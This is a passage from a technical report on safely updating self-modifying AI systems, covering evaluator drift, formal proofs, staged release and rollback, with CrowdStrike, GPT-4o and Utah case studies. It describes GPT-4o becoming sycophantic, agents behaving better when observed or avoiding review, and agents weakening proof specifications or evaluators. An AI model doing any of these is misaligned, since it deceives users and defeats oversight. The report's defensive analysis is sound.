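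Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only on data collected after each proposal. They also mention methods from machine-learning competitions, in which many entrants are scored on the same hidden test set. One, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set amount. These methods can't evaluate a model that uses a measurement missing from the old records, so a manufacturer that adds a new sensor still needs new test data.

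### Measuring risk when the evaluator changes

An agent can get worse at obeying permissions while it gets better at its tasks, so a series of task scores reveals little about safety. Gong and colleagues propose measuring each kind of harm separately, with a reference evaluator J\* and a test environment E\* that stay the same. If *r* is the measured risk, such as the share of tasks in which the agent takes a harmful action, the change from one update is

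Δr\* = r(Sₜ₊₁; J\*, E\*) − r(Sₜ; J\*, E\*)

A positive value means the measured risk went up. Because the reference is fixed, these changes add up exactly to the difference between the first version and the latest, so comparing one update at a time can't hide a slow decline. The measure doesn't establish that the update caused the change.

Their other measure concerns selection. Let qₖ be candidate *k*'s share of the proposals, pₖ its weight after selection, and rₖ\* the risk of applying it, measured under the same fixed reference. The *selection-induced risk shift* is

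Δsel = Σ pₖ rₖ\* − Σ qₖ rₖ\*

In their example, two equally weighted proposals have harmful-action rates of 0.10 and 0.30, which average 0.20. If the evaluator always picks the riskier proposal, the shift is 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10. This could happen when the riskier proposal finishes more tasks by ignoring permissions and the evaluator counts only finished tasks.

To calculate the shift, developers have to keep and test the rejected candidates, which ordinary release records may not cover. A shift of zero does not prove that the system is safe. If both proposals had a rate of 0.30, selection would add nothing to the rate, but the system would still take harmful actions in 30 percent of its tasks. Developers therefore need to consider the two measures together.

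Both depend on the reference staying fixed, but many self-improving systems use evaluators that change. *Evaluator drift* is a change in the criteria for judging updates. For example, a judge trained on a system's own outputs may become more permissive. The illustrative figures below show how this can affect a series of scores, assuming the original judge catches every harmful action.

| Version | Harmful-action rate | Share caught by the current judge | Reported rate |
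|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 14% | 65% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 16% | 50% | 8.0% |

The reported rate falls by 2 points while the real one rises by 6. Auditing the records would not uncover the error, because each number correctly records what the judge found, but rescoring saved versions with the current judge would. If that judge also catches half of version 1's harmful actions, it will give version 1 a rate of 5 percent, compared with 8 percent for version 4, showing that version 4 is worse. This is a reason to archive old versions in a form that still runs, along with the judges that scored them.

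A judge that never changes can be biased from the start, and it may miss kinds of failure that appear only in later versions. Gong and colleagues recommend keeping the earlier references when adding new tests, and scoring some versions with both. They also warn that a different judge isn't necessarily independent, since two judges trained on similar data may miss the same failures. Restricting the system's access to its evaluator helps, although a system that can alter the evaluator needs stronger controls.

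### Whether cheaper proofs change the picture

Every test described so far draws conclusions from a sample, so errors build up over repeated use. A mathematical proof covers every input within its stated limits. If each new version comes with a proof of the same property, the thousandth version has that property as surely as the first, with no margin to use up. Trying many candidates doesn't weaken the result either, because a sound proof checker rejects an invalid proof however often an agent tries. Kleppmann (2025) similarly argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

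Until recently, this took too much work for most software. One well-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), specifying it took experts years. Updates would be especially burdensome, because engineers have to repair the proof whenever the code changes.

AI has greatly reduced the work that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries come from Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make them crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test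 Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that, for 239 test programs, any input under 64 MB leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

Anthropic's method starts from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on one generated input after another and report any crash. Anthropic turned each test into a statement about all inputs up to the size limit, which Claude then had to prove. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines and says that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. A result on this scale makes it realistic to re-prove a property after every update,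 as part of regression testing.

A proof still needs a stated property, and "does not crash" is unusually easy to state because it means the same thing for almost any program. But many serious faults don't involve a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that bugs that break the implicit rules for how software should work rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. An infusion pump that delivers ten times the right dose without crashing satisfies a no-crash proof, so someone has to specify the right dose before a proof can rule out the overdose.

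AI can write these specifications too, but much less reliably than it can prove them. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, describe a test in which an AI system had to translate a deliberately false algebra statement into formal language. The statement was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement counted as true, and a checker would accept a proof of it. In another study they cite, an agent produced formal statements that compiled 89.5 percent of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5 percent of the time.

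The mathematical model of a program can also differ from the program. When researchers asked Claude to model a piece of database software, it essentially reproduced the specification from a well-known research paper. Its version passed every check but had little to do with the actual code. Anthropic's library proofs largely avoid this problem because they are about the compiled code itself, although they still rely on the models of the processor and operating system.

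For the hospital alarm, a proof could show that no reading from the monitor crashes the software, that the alarm sounds within a set time once the score crosses the threshold, and that the retraining code can't write to the test set. Whether the alarm catches 90 percent of deteriorations depends on future patients and on clinicians' judgments about who was deteriorating, so the manufacturer can't prove it and still needs test data, a margin and a fixed reference.

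The same division works for the office agent that writes its own invoice programs. Developers could require a proof that each new program stays within its folder and network limits, and keep the test on past invoices for everything else. The agent could attempt the proof thousands of times without making the result less reliable, as long as it can't change the property being proved. An agent rewarded for finished proofs may find it easier to weaken that property than to fix the program, so the specification that defines it needs the same protection as the evaluator.

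## Releasing a change in stages

A retrained alarm can pass every test on recorded patient data and still fail on a real ward, perhaps because the ward's monitors report blood oxygen less often than the monitors that produced the data. Staged release allows for faults that testing missed by limiting how many people a new version can harm before anyone has seen it work. It also provides evidence that old records can't. It works very well against frequent, obvious faults, and much less well against rare or slow ones.

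### The forms of staged release

The most cautious form of staged release is *shadow running*, in which the new version processes live inputs but nobody acts on its output. A manufacturer could run a retrained alarm silently for a month and compare its warnings with those of the version in service. Nurses never hear the silent warnings, so the comparison can't show whether they would respond. Treatment prompted by the old version can also make the new version's correct warnings look false.

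The other forms put the new version to work, with limits on how many people it affects or how freely it acts.

| Form | How it works | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The new version runs on live inputs, but only the old version's output counts | Crashes, delays, disagreements with the old version | Effects of acting on the output |
| Small first group, or *canary* | A few users or machines get the new version | Common failures that appear quickly | Rare failures, and conditions absent from the group |
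| Widening steps with stop criteria | The group grows, say from 1 to 10 to 100 percent, unless a measure crosses a limit | Less common failures, and problems that depend on scale | Slow failures, and anything nobody measures |
| Supervised use that loosens | People approve every output, later review them afterward, and finally check a sample | Errors that a reviewer recognizes | Errors that reviewers share, and harm that appears after the review |

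Stop criteria must allow for bad events that would happen anyway. Suppose 2 percent of patients have a serious event under the old alarm. In a first group of 100 patients, an equally good new version would produce five or more events about 5 percent of the time, so the manufacturer might decide to stop at five. If the new version doubles the rate to 4 percent, the count will reach five only 37 percent of the time, so the release will usually go ahead. A larger group would help, as would running the old version on a similar ward at the same time. The manufacturer should also set the limit beforehand, because a team that has already seen five events can easily find reasons to call them a coincidence.

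### Practice in four industries

Cloud operators can stage a release most easily, since they can move a small share of requests to the new version and move it back within seconds. *Statement 36* of Australia's government standard for AI recommends that agencies plan both rollout and rollback, shift traffic gradually between old and new deployments, and check that a new system is stable before sending it requests. The system should return automatically to the last stable version after a critical failure that the agency has defined in advance. People should decide how to handle other failures. None of the statement's four criteria sets the size or length of a stage. The checks it describes suit ordinary software better than AI, because a model that promptly gives wrong answers can pass a health check.

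Carmakers can send an over-the-air update first to cars their employees drive, then to a small share of customers, then to everyone else. UN Regulation 156 still requires them to check whether the update affects the vehicle's approval. Cars produce evidence about an update more slowly than servers do. A braking fault may depend on an unusual traffic situation, and a battery fault may appear only in winter, so releasing the update first to cars in a warm region might not reveal it.

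The FDA asks medical device manufacturers to state in their change plans whether every hospital will get the same version, which greatly affects how a change can be staged. If they all do, a trouble-free month at one hospital is some evidence that the change will work at the next. If the software adapts separately to each site, each hospital has its own version, and each version needs its own stages.

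In aviation, most stages take place before any passenger is on board. Engineers test new software in simulators and on ground rigs, then on a parked aircraft, then in flight with test pilots. Airlines put it into service only after approval. But regulators sometimes extend permissions as airlines gain experience. In 1985 the FAA began to allow twin-engine airliners on routes up to 120 minutes from the nearest suitable airport, and in 1988 it raised the limit to 180 minutes for airlines with a year's experience at the 120-minute limit.

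### The CrowdStrike update that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, includes a sensor that runs deep inside the operating system of customers' computers. As of July 2024, CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned* points out that updates to "Rapid Response Content", the files that define which suspicious behavior the sensor looks for, did not go through these steps. CrowdStrike classed these files as configuration data, not code, and wanted to send them out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly.

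On July 19, one of these files made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Withdrawing it protected only the computers that had not yet received it. The number of Windows sensors online took ten days to return to about 99 percent of its earlier level.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definition file, which listed 21 inputs for this type of content, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. Earlier files and the company's tests accepted any value for input 21, so the sensor never tried to read it. The new file required a specific value. When the sensor tried to read the missing input, it read memory beyond the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's validation program had passed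 the file because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike had released four files of this type in March and April without trouble, and it lists those successes among its reasons for trusting the new one. But none of the four files used input 21, so their success was no evidence about it.

A canary would almost certainly have caught this fault. An affected computer crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a relevant notification, so a handful of test machines should have revealed the problem quickly. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists as complete the addition of a canary and successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step to collect data. Customers can also choose where and when to install these updates. This choice protects cautious customers but could weaken the staging, because if every hospital waited, the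 early groups would contain no hospitals.

Releasing security software in stages leaves customers exposed to a new attack while they wait for the update. But even a half-hour canary release would help catch faults that crash a computer within minutes, and a delay that short seems acceptable.

An organization could easily repeat CrowdStrike's mistake with a self-modifying agent. It might release each new model in stages but let changes to the agent's notes and skills take effect immediately because it treats them as data. Like Rapid Response Content, these files can change what the software does without changing its code.

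### How much a clean stage proves

By the earlier 3/*n* rule, after a stage of 300 cases without a failure, the manufacturer can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below 1 percent. A fault that affects 1 case in 1,000 has only a 26 percent chance of appearing in 300 cases. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the manufacturer needs about 475 cases to claim a rate below 1 percent.

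The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives

T ≈ 3/λ

Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is no more than one per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

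Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers fix faults, but Butler and Finelli found that this still takes far too much testing. The other is to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure rates, which assumes that the programs fail independently. Confirming that assumption at such low rates would take the same enormous amount of testing. The same doubt applies to two AI models trained on similar data.

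A million simulated copies of an AI agent running in parallel would accumulate three billion hours in 125 days, but the result would apply to real use only as far as the simulation matches it. A situation that the simulation omits stays untested however many copies run. For very low failure rates, developers therefore need other evidence, such as compliance with DO-178C's requirements for design and verification, and staged release can only add to it.

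### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing staged release with AI that prescribes medicine. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has approved an acne service from the company Nolla Health, with three stages of physician review. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the service is for adults whose acne isn't severe, and the AI uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to select from topical treatments approved in advance. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

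An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, covers prescription renewals. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets larger stages. The last column below applies the 3/*n* rule, assuming that each patient has one prescription and that a physician reviews every prescription and would recognize any error.

| Stage | Physician's role | Error rate still possible after a clean stage |
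|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it goes out | 3% |
| Nolla, stage of 500 patients | Reviews daily, after the AI has issued the prescriptions | 0.6% |
| Nolla, later patients | Reviews a sample each week | Depends on the sample |
| Doctronic, first 250 patients | Reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, next 1,000 patients | Reviews each renewal afterward | 0.3% |

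These numbers seem reasonable for acne creams, since most errors would do limited harm, but they would be much too small for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. The results of each stage will probably also be hard to interpret. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations. If they disagreed with 4 percent, there would be about 20 disagreements among 500 patients, and someone would have to judge which were errors.

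The weekly sample is the least certain part. Suppose the AI issues 500 prescriptions a week, physicians check 50 of them, and a new fault makes 1 in 100 wrong. The sample would have about a 41 percent chance of including at least one of that week's five errors. After four weeks, the chance of having caught one would be about 88 percent, but 20 patients would already have received a wrong prescription.

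All these figures depend on the reviewers, who may not be independent. Nolla's chief medical advisor is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. Reviewers who see the AI's choice before making their own may also agree with it too readily. The company could check for this by asking some physicians to choose a treatment without seeing the AI's choice.

Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase about three months after launch, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. By then, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and clinicians as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians over the first five months.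 The sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent review.

The stages did not reassure Utah's medical licensing board, which strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in April 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Sara Gerke, a law professor, had a separate concern about Nolla's pilot. She told ASCO AI in Oncology that the service may count as a medical device that needs FDA review, and that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones.

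### When the system changes during a stage

A stage provides evidence about later use only if the system stays the same, the later use resembles the stage, and the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Even a conventional release can fail the first condition. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written approval, signed by all parties, for any change to Nolla's protocol. But the underlying model could change without any change to the protocol, and the reviews of the first 500 patients would then apply to a model no longer in use.

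The self-retraining alarm produces a new version every month. In a unit that admits 50 patients a month, each version would be used on only 50 patients before the next one replaced it, so even a month without malfunctions could not rule out a malfunction rate of up to 6 percent. To reach 300 patients, the manufacturer can freeze the model for six months or run the same version in six similar units for one month. The alarm can keep collecting records for the next retraining while the model is frozen, so freezing delays improvements but loses no data.

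Freezing an agent's memory is less satisfactory, because the test would not cover how the agent behaves once it can save notes and act on them. Developers could instead test the learning process, for example by starting 300 copies from the same baseline and letting each one work and learn separately for 30 days. Each copy would count as one trial, however many tasks it completed, because its tasks share a memory. If no copy caused harm, the developers could claim that fewer than 1 percent of such 30-day runs would cause harm.

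That claim applies even to an agent that can rewrite its own updater, as long as the tasks are representative and the agent can't alter the records of harm. But it covers only the first 30 days. Developers could keep the agent within that period by returning it to its baseline every 30 days, although it would lose whatever it had learned unless people approved and tested a new baseline.

The way people use a system can change after an early stage, even if the software stays the same. The first users are often volunteers with simple needs, and people may bring harder cases once they trust the system. Attackers also have more reason to target a service after it becomes popular. Outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities, while the Utah office judged that its safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users. A small stage of typical users would probably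 not have revealed those vulnerabilities.

Software can behave differently when it is being observed. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. A self-modifying agent could develop similar behavior without anyone intending it. Suppose the office agent takes a risky shortcut with invoices, and people reject the result whenever they review it. If the agent learns that people review only invoices above $10,000, it may keep using the shortcut on smaller ones. Its record during a fully supervised stage would then be better than its later conduct.

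Random checks that the agent can't predict make this less likely. Reviewers should choose the sample only after the agent has finished, and the agent's tools should look the same at every stage. If the error rate in the random sample is clearly higher than under full review, the developers should return to the stricter stage. These precautions are weaker if the agent can read the review schedule or infer it from which of its actions people correct.

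Stages also limit how often a system can change. Four stages of a week each allow 13 releases a year if each release finishes before the next begins. An agent that writes 20 skills a week would accumulate about 80 for each release. If one skill made the release fail, engineers could find it by repeatedly testing half of the remaining skills, which would take up to seven more trials. If two skills caused the failure only in combination, the search could take much longer. Smaller releases would make faults easier to trace. A stage of a few hours may be enough for skills that can only read and write files in one folder, but skills that can send money or messages need longer stages, because the harm may be discovered only when a supplier or customer complains.

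## Undoing a change: what rollback restores and what it cannot

If a supplier complains that the office agent has paid the wrong account, the developers can restore last week's version within minutes. That prevents further wrong payments but does not recover the money already sent. Notes that the agent wrote under the faulty version may also continue to affect its work.

### Software, accumulated state and the world

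Undoing a change may mean restoring the software, the state the system has built up while running, or the world it has acted on.

| What to restore | Hospital alarm | Office agent | What rollback can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Weights, alarm threshold, program code | Model, tools, standing instructions | Full restoration, if a working copy exists |
| Accumulated state | Patient records, labels for the next retraining | Notes, skills, half-finished tasks | A return to the snapshot, losing whatever the system has saved since |
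| The world | Patients whose deterioration it missed, nurses who no longer trust it | Payments, emails, deleted files | Nothing directly; people have to take new steps, such as asking for a refund |

In a locked alarm, software and state are clearly separate. An agent's skills are both, because they are code that the agent has accumulated. If the developers restore only the model, a faulty skill stays in use. If they roll everything back ten days, an agent that saves 40 notes a day loses 400, most of which were probably harmless.

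Even a complete restoration doesn't recreate the earlier situation. In Gong and colleagues' notation, returning the system to an earlier version *k* at time *t* gives the configuration

Z = (Sₖ, Eₜ, Jₜ, Uₜ)

which combines an old system with today's surroundings, evaluator and updater. Nobody may have tested that combination. If the ward has bought new monitors since March, the March version of the alarm has never run with them.

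The updater can also reintroduce a fault after a rollback. Suppose the self-retraining alarm learns from a batch of mislabeled records and the hospital restores the previous version. At the end of the month, the alarm retrains on the same records and develops much the same fault. The manufacturer therefore has to pause retraining, or remove the suspect records, until it knows the cause.

### What has to be in place beforehand

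A rollback depends on five conditions, most of which the developer has to arrange before anything goes wrong.

1. *A kept snapshot.* The developer has a complete copy of the earlier version and has checked that it still runs.
2. *Compatible data.* The earlier version can read what the newer one has written.
3. *A trigger.* Someone has decided in advance which results will prompt a rollback.
4. *Quick detection.* Monitoring reveals those results soon after they occur.
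5. *Someone able to act.* A person or a separate program has the authority and the technical means to restore the earlier version, including at night.

If each of the five conditions holds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five hold at once only about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Rehearsing a rollback is the obvious way to find out which condition doesn't hold.

Data compatibility is easy to overlook because the earlier version worked with the earlier data. Suppose an update to the alarm stores blood oxygen as 0.92 instead of 92. After a rollback, the old version reads this as 0.92 percent and sounds the alarm for every patient. Restoring the old database as well would fix this, but the ward would lose every reading since the update. It is better for the new version to write both formats until the manufacturer no longer expects to roll back.

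The fifth condition can fail for technical reasons too. After CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file, technicians still had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. A rollback mechanism should therefore not depend on the software being rolled back. A self-modifying agent should also be unable to alter the mechanism, or a bad change could disable it.

Rolling back an update also brings back the faults it repaired. If one of those was a security hole, attackers may by then know about it. The developers have to judge which version would do more harm in the days before a corrected one is ready, and sometimes keeping the faulty new version is the better choice.

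### What the vehicle and medical-device rules ask for

UNECE's Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to ensure that, after a failed or interrupted over-the-air update, a vehicle can return its systems to their previous version or enter a *safe state*, an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk. The update may go ahead only if the vehicle has enough power to complete it and for a possible recovery. The manufacturer must also show how it can tell the user whether the update succeeded.

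These provisions suit an update that stops halfway because the battery runs down, but they don't clearly cover one that installs correctly and then makes the car brake late. The regulation doesn't define "failed", but the surrounding paragraphs are about installing and activating software. A manufacturer that discovered late braking after a month would probably have to send out the old software as a new update, after checking that it suits each car's current configuration. The manufacturer would know which configuration to restore, because it must record the configuration of every approved system before and after an update.

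The safe state is a useful alternative to rollback for cars, which can often reach it by not starting. It is less useful for the hospital alarm, because switching the alarm off leaves patients unmonitored. The ward needs either the earlier version or a backup that keeps working.

In its December 2024 guidance on change plans, the FDA asks only one question about rollback, which is whether there will be "criteria and/or a plan" to return devices to a previous version, "if applicable". It comes at the end of a list about monitoring, which also includes questions about how the manufacturer will track adverse events for different updates, notice changes in particular groups of patients, and respond if an update leads to more adverse events than earlier versions did.

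Together, these questions address the case of a model that installs correctly but performs badly, which the vehicle rule seems to leave out. Unlike that rule, they are not binding, and the manufacturer sets its own criteria. Neither the FDA's rollback question nor the corresponding paragraph of Regulation 156 gives a time limit or mentions data that the newer version has written.

A good plan for the alarm would guarantee that an interrupted installation can be undone, as for cars, and would also name the results that trigger a later rollback. For instance, the hospital might restore the earlier version if clinicians confirm that the new one missed three deteriorations in a week that the earlier one would have caught. To apply that rule, the manufacturer has to keep the earlier version running silently, which also confirms every day that the snapshot still works.

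### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company says this behavior can raise safety concerns around mental health and emotional reliance.

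OpenAI began the rollback on April 28. By April 29 it had restored the earlier version for free users and expected to finish with paying users later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI therefore took about three days to notice the problem and decide to act, and about one day to reverse the change.

OpenAI hadn't caught the problem before release. Its automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had generally looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no release test that specifically measured sycophancy.

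The cause also made the fault hard to detect. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it had given too much weight in training to immediate "thumbs up" ratings. People often like an answer that agrees with them, so an automatic rollback tied to falling ratings might never have started. A rollback trigger needs to measure something other than the signal the developer used to train the model.

OpenAI restored an earlier snapshot of the model, which changed how ChatGPT answered from then on. The rollback could not reverse decisions that people had already made on the model's advice. Replies from those days also remained in users' conversations, where they can influence the model's answers if a user continues the conversation. Ratings that users gave during those days can also push the next version toward the same behavior unless the developer excludes them from later training.

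### How much a rollback leaves in place

A simple formula shows how quickly irreversible actions accumulate. If *N* systems run a faulty version, each takes *a* irreversible actions an hour, and detection takes *T* hours, the number of actions that rollback leaves in place is

X = N × a × T

If 1,000 systems each take 2 actions an hour and detection takes 6 hours, X is 12,000. If a staged release had updated only 1 percent of the systems, X would be 120.

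That second figure assumes that detection still takes six hours, but it may take longer because a small group produces fewer signs of trouble. Suppose the developers notice a fault only after a certain number of complaints, and it takes 12,000 actions to produce that many. Ten systems need 600 hours, or 25 days, to take 12,000 actions, so the staged release prevents no harm. It reduces harm only if someone monitors the small group closely enough to notice a handful of errors.

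The formula also treats the rollback as instant. If the developers take two hours to restore all 1,000 systems at a steady rate, an average of 500 are still running the faulty version during that time. These systems take another 2,000 actions, for a total of 14,000.

Not all of these actions are wrong. If the fault affects 5 percent of payments, about 600 of the 12,000 went to the wrong account, and someone has to find them. This is much easier if the log records which version made each payment. Staff can then run the same invoices through the restored version and start by checking those where the two versions give different results.

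The same method could help patients. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will rerun data from previous use on an updated model, and whether they plan to tell people if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. After a rollback, a hospital could rerun the affected days' records on the restored alarm and look for patients whose deterioration the faulty version missed. Some of them would still be on the ward and might benefit from treatment, though for others the check would come too late.

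Developers can also lower X by delaying actions that they can't reverse. If the system holds each action for *h* hours before carrying it out, and a rollback cancels everything in the queue, then

X = N × a × max(0, T − h)

A four-hour hold reduces the 12,000 actions to 4,000, and a six-hour hold reduces them to zero. Most supplier payments can be held until the next morning, but an alarm for a patient in danger can't wait, so its manufacturer has to rely on small groups and fast detection.

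### Damage that restored software cannot repair

Luo and colleagues list reversibility among the main differences between digital systems and robots that improve themselves. Developers can often restore a digital system from a snapshot. They can restore a robot's software too, but rolling it back doesn't repair an object the robot has damaged, and a person may have to reset the scene before the next attempt.

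A robot's body also changes with use, as grippers wear and calibration drifts. Suppose a robot learns in January to hold glass vials with just enough force, and an update in June makes it drop some. By then its grip pads have worn smooth, so if engineers roll back to the January version, it may drop vials too, although it never did in January. They need to retest it on the worn gripper before relying on it.

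Gong and colleagues point out that on a power grid, reverting an unsafe control policy cannot by itself restore stability or stop a cascade of failures that has already begun. Operators would first have to contain the cascade, perhaps by cutting power to some customers. The earlier policy might even be a poor choice for the damaged grid if its developers had tested it only on an intact one.

Digital actions can be just as final. Nobody can unsend an email, and if an agent publishes a password, anyone who read it still knows it after the page is deleted. The owner can change the password, which is a *compensating action*, a new step that offsets an earlier one without reversing it. Refund requests and corrected prescriptions work the same way. When developers take the snapshot, they could also list who can offset each kind of action and how long they have. If an action could cause harm that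 nothing can offset, such as a fatal overdose, a person should approve it before the system carries it out.

### When a flawed skill has descendants

An agent's skills may seem the easiest thing to restore because they are usually ordinary files. Developers can keep every version, as programmers do with code, and restore last week's version in seconds. That rollback may be nearly enough for an agent whose programs only read invoices from one folder and write results to another.

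Restoring the skill library may not undo all the effects of a flawed skill that has already been used. Suppose the office agent writes a skill that treats credit notes as invoices. Over the next month, it adapts the skill for two other document types, saves a note describing the method as reliable, and shares a copy with another team's agent. The company also trains a smaller model on the results. Restoring the library removes the skill and its two adaptations, but leaves the note, the copy and the smaller model.

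How far the flaw spreads depends on how often the system reuses its own work. If each affected item influences *b* new ones every week, the total after *k* weeks is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵏ

With b = 2, 63 items are affected after five weeks. With b = 0.5, the total never reaches 2. Real reuse is less regular, but a delay in detection matters far more when affected items multiply than when they add up.

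Restoring an entire skill library to the day before a flaw appeared is simple, but an agent that writes 20 skills a week would lose 100 if the flaw were found five weeks later. Gong and colleagues recommend tracing the flawed item's descendants instead, then quarantining or retesting those the flaw may have affected and keeping the rest where possible. This requires developers to keep a map of which versions, skills and data sets came from which, whether through copying, training, merging or reuse. They can then report how many descendants a flaw has affected and how many steps it has traveled.

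The report should distinguish descendants that passed a test from those that have not been tested or can no longer be reached. Suppose the map contains 63 suspect items. Developers test 40 and find the flaw in 25. They haven't yet tested another 18, and the last 5 belong to a customer who won't share them. A report of 25 faulty items would be accurate but would omit the 23 whose condition is unknown.

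The map shows where a flaw could have spread but doesn't prove that it did, because two skills may have the same fault if each was learned separately from the same bad document. An incomplete map doesn't help much, and agents often obscure the connections when they summarize and rewrite what they have stored. Gong and colleagues describe one approach to this problem, MemTX, which separates writing an item to memory from accepting it as a belief. It also records where each item came from, whether it is still valid and what depends on it.

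Searching the training data for visible traces of a flaw may not work when another model generated that data. The same survey cites research on "subliminal learning", in which a trait passed from one model to another through generated data that didn't openly express it. A company that searched its training data for misread credit notes could therefore miss other tendencies that came with them. Trained models are also hard to repair selectively, because training spreads its effects across many parameters. A correction may damage useful abilities or leave part of the behavior in place. Restoring the weights from before the flawed data and retraining without it is cleaner, but the company has to pay for the training again.

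### Testing whether a repair has worked

Gong and colleagues propose a source-removal experiment to measure how much of a flaw remains after its source is removed. They describe the procedure but report no results from it.

1. Save a baseline, let the system adapt for a while, and then introduce a controlled fault, such as misleading documents or feedback.
2. Allow later updates to absorb its effects.
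3. Remove the source, but leave the changed system as it is.
4. Test the system before repairing anything, while making sure that it doesn't meet the same fault again.
5. Repair it or roll it back, let it resume learning, and check whether the fault returns and whether useful abilities have survived.

The invented figures below show how developers might interpret the outcome. In this example, a matched copy of the agent that was never exposed to the fault takes a harmful action in 2 percent of its tasks throughout.

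| Stage | Harmful-action rate | Share of the original increase that remains |
|---|---|---|
| After absorbing the fault | 20% | 100% |
| After removal of the source | 14% | 67% |
| After restoration of the skill library | 5% | 17% |
| After four more weeks of learning | 11% | 50% |

Deleting the misleading documents removes only a third of the increase. Restoring the skills removes much more, but 3 points remain, which suggests that something outside the library, perhaps the agent's notes, still contains the fault. The later rise to 11 percent suggests that the agent is rebuilding what the developers removed.

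To find out what is responsible, the developers can run two matched copies after the repair and freeze one channel, such as memory writing, in only one of them. The effect of that channel on a safety measure *g* after *h* steps is the average difference

Γ = E[g(Z with updates) − g(Z with the channel frozen)]

If the harmful-action rate rises to 11 percent in the copy that writes to memory and stays at 5 percent in the copy that doesn't, memory writing accounts for 6 points of it. Giving both copies the same series of tasks isolates the effect of updating. Letting each copy choose its own tasks also captures how a changed agent alters the situations it later encounters, so the two designs can produce different results.

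Gong and colleagues list incomplete recovery as an open problem in the field, because a failure can remain in the system after it stops appearing in the current tests. They argue that recovery criteria should cover the remaining risk, the abilities that survive, the effects on descendants, and whether the fault comes back as the system continues to learn. A clean test the day after a repair is no evidence that the fault won't come back. The developers in the example would have seen 5 percent and might have closed the case, so they need to keep testing through several more rounds of updates and compare each new version with the repaired one.

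## Limiting and stopping a system while it runs

Restoring an earlier version may take too long when a machine is moving. If an update makes a drone fly toward a crowd, engineers don't have an hour to reinstall last month's software. A safeguard has to act within a second, before anyone has worked out what is wrong with the update. Engineers therefore surround the component being updated with a smaller, unchanging one that can intervene.

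### The Simplex architecture

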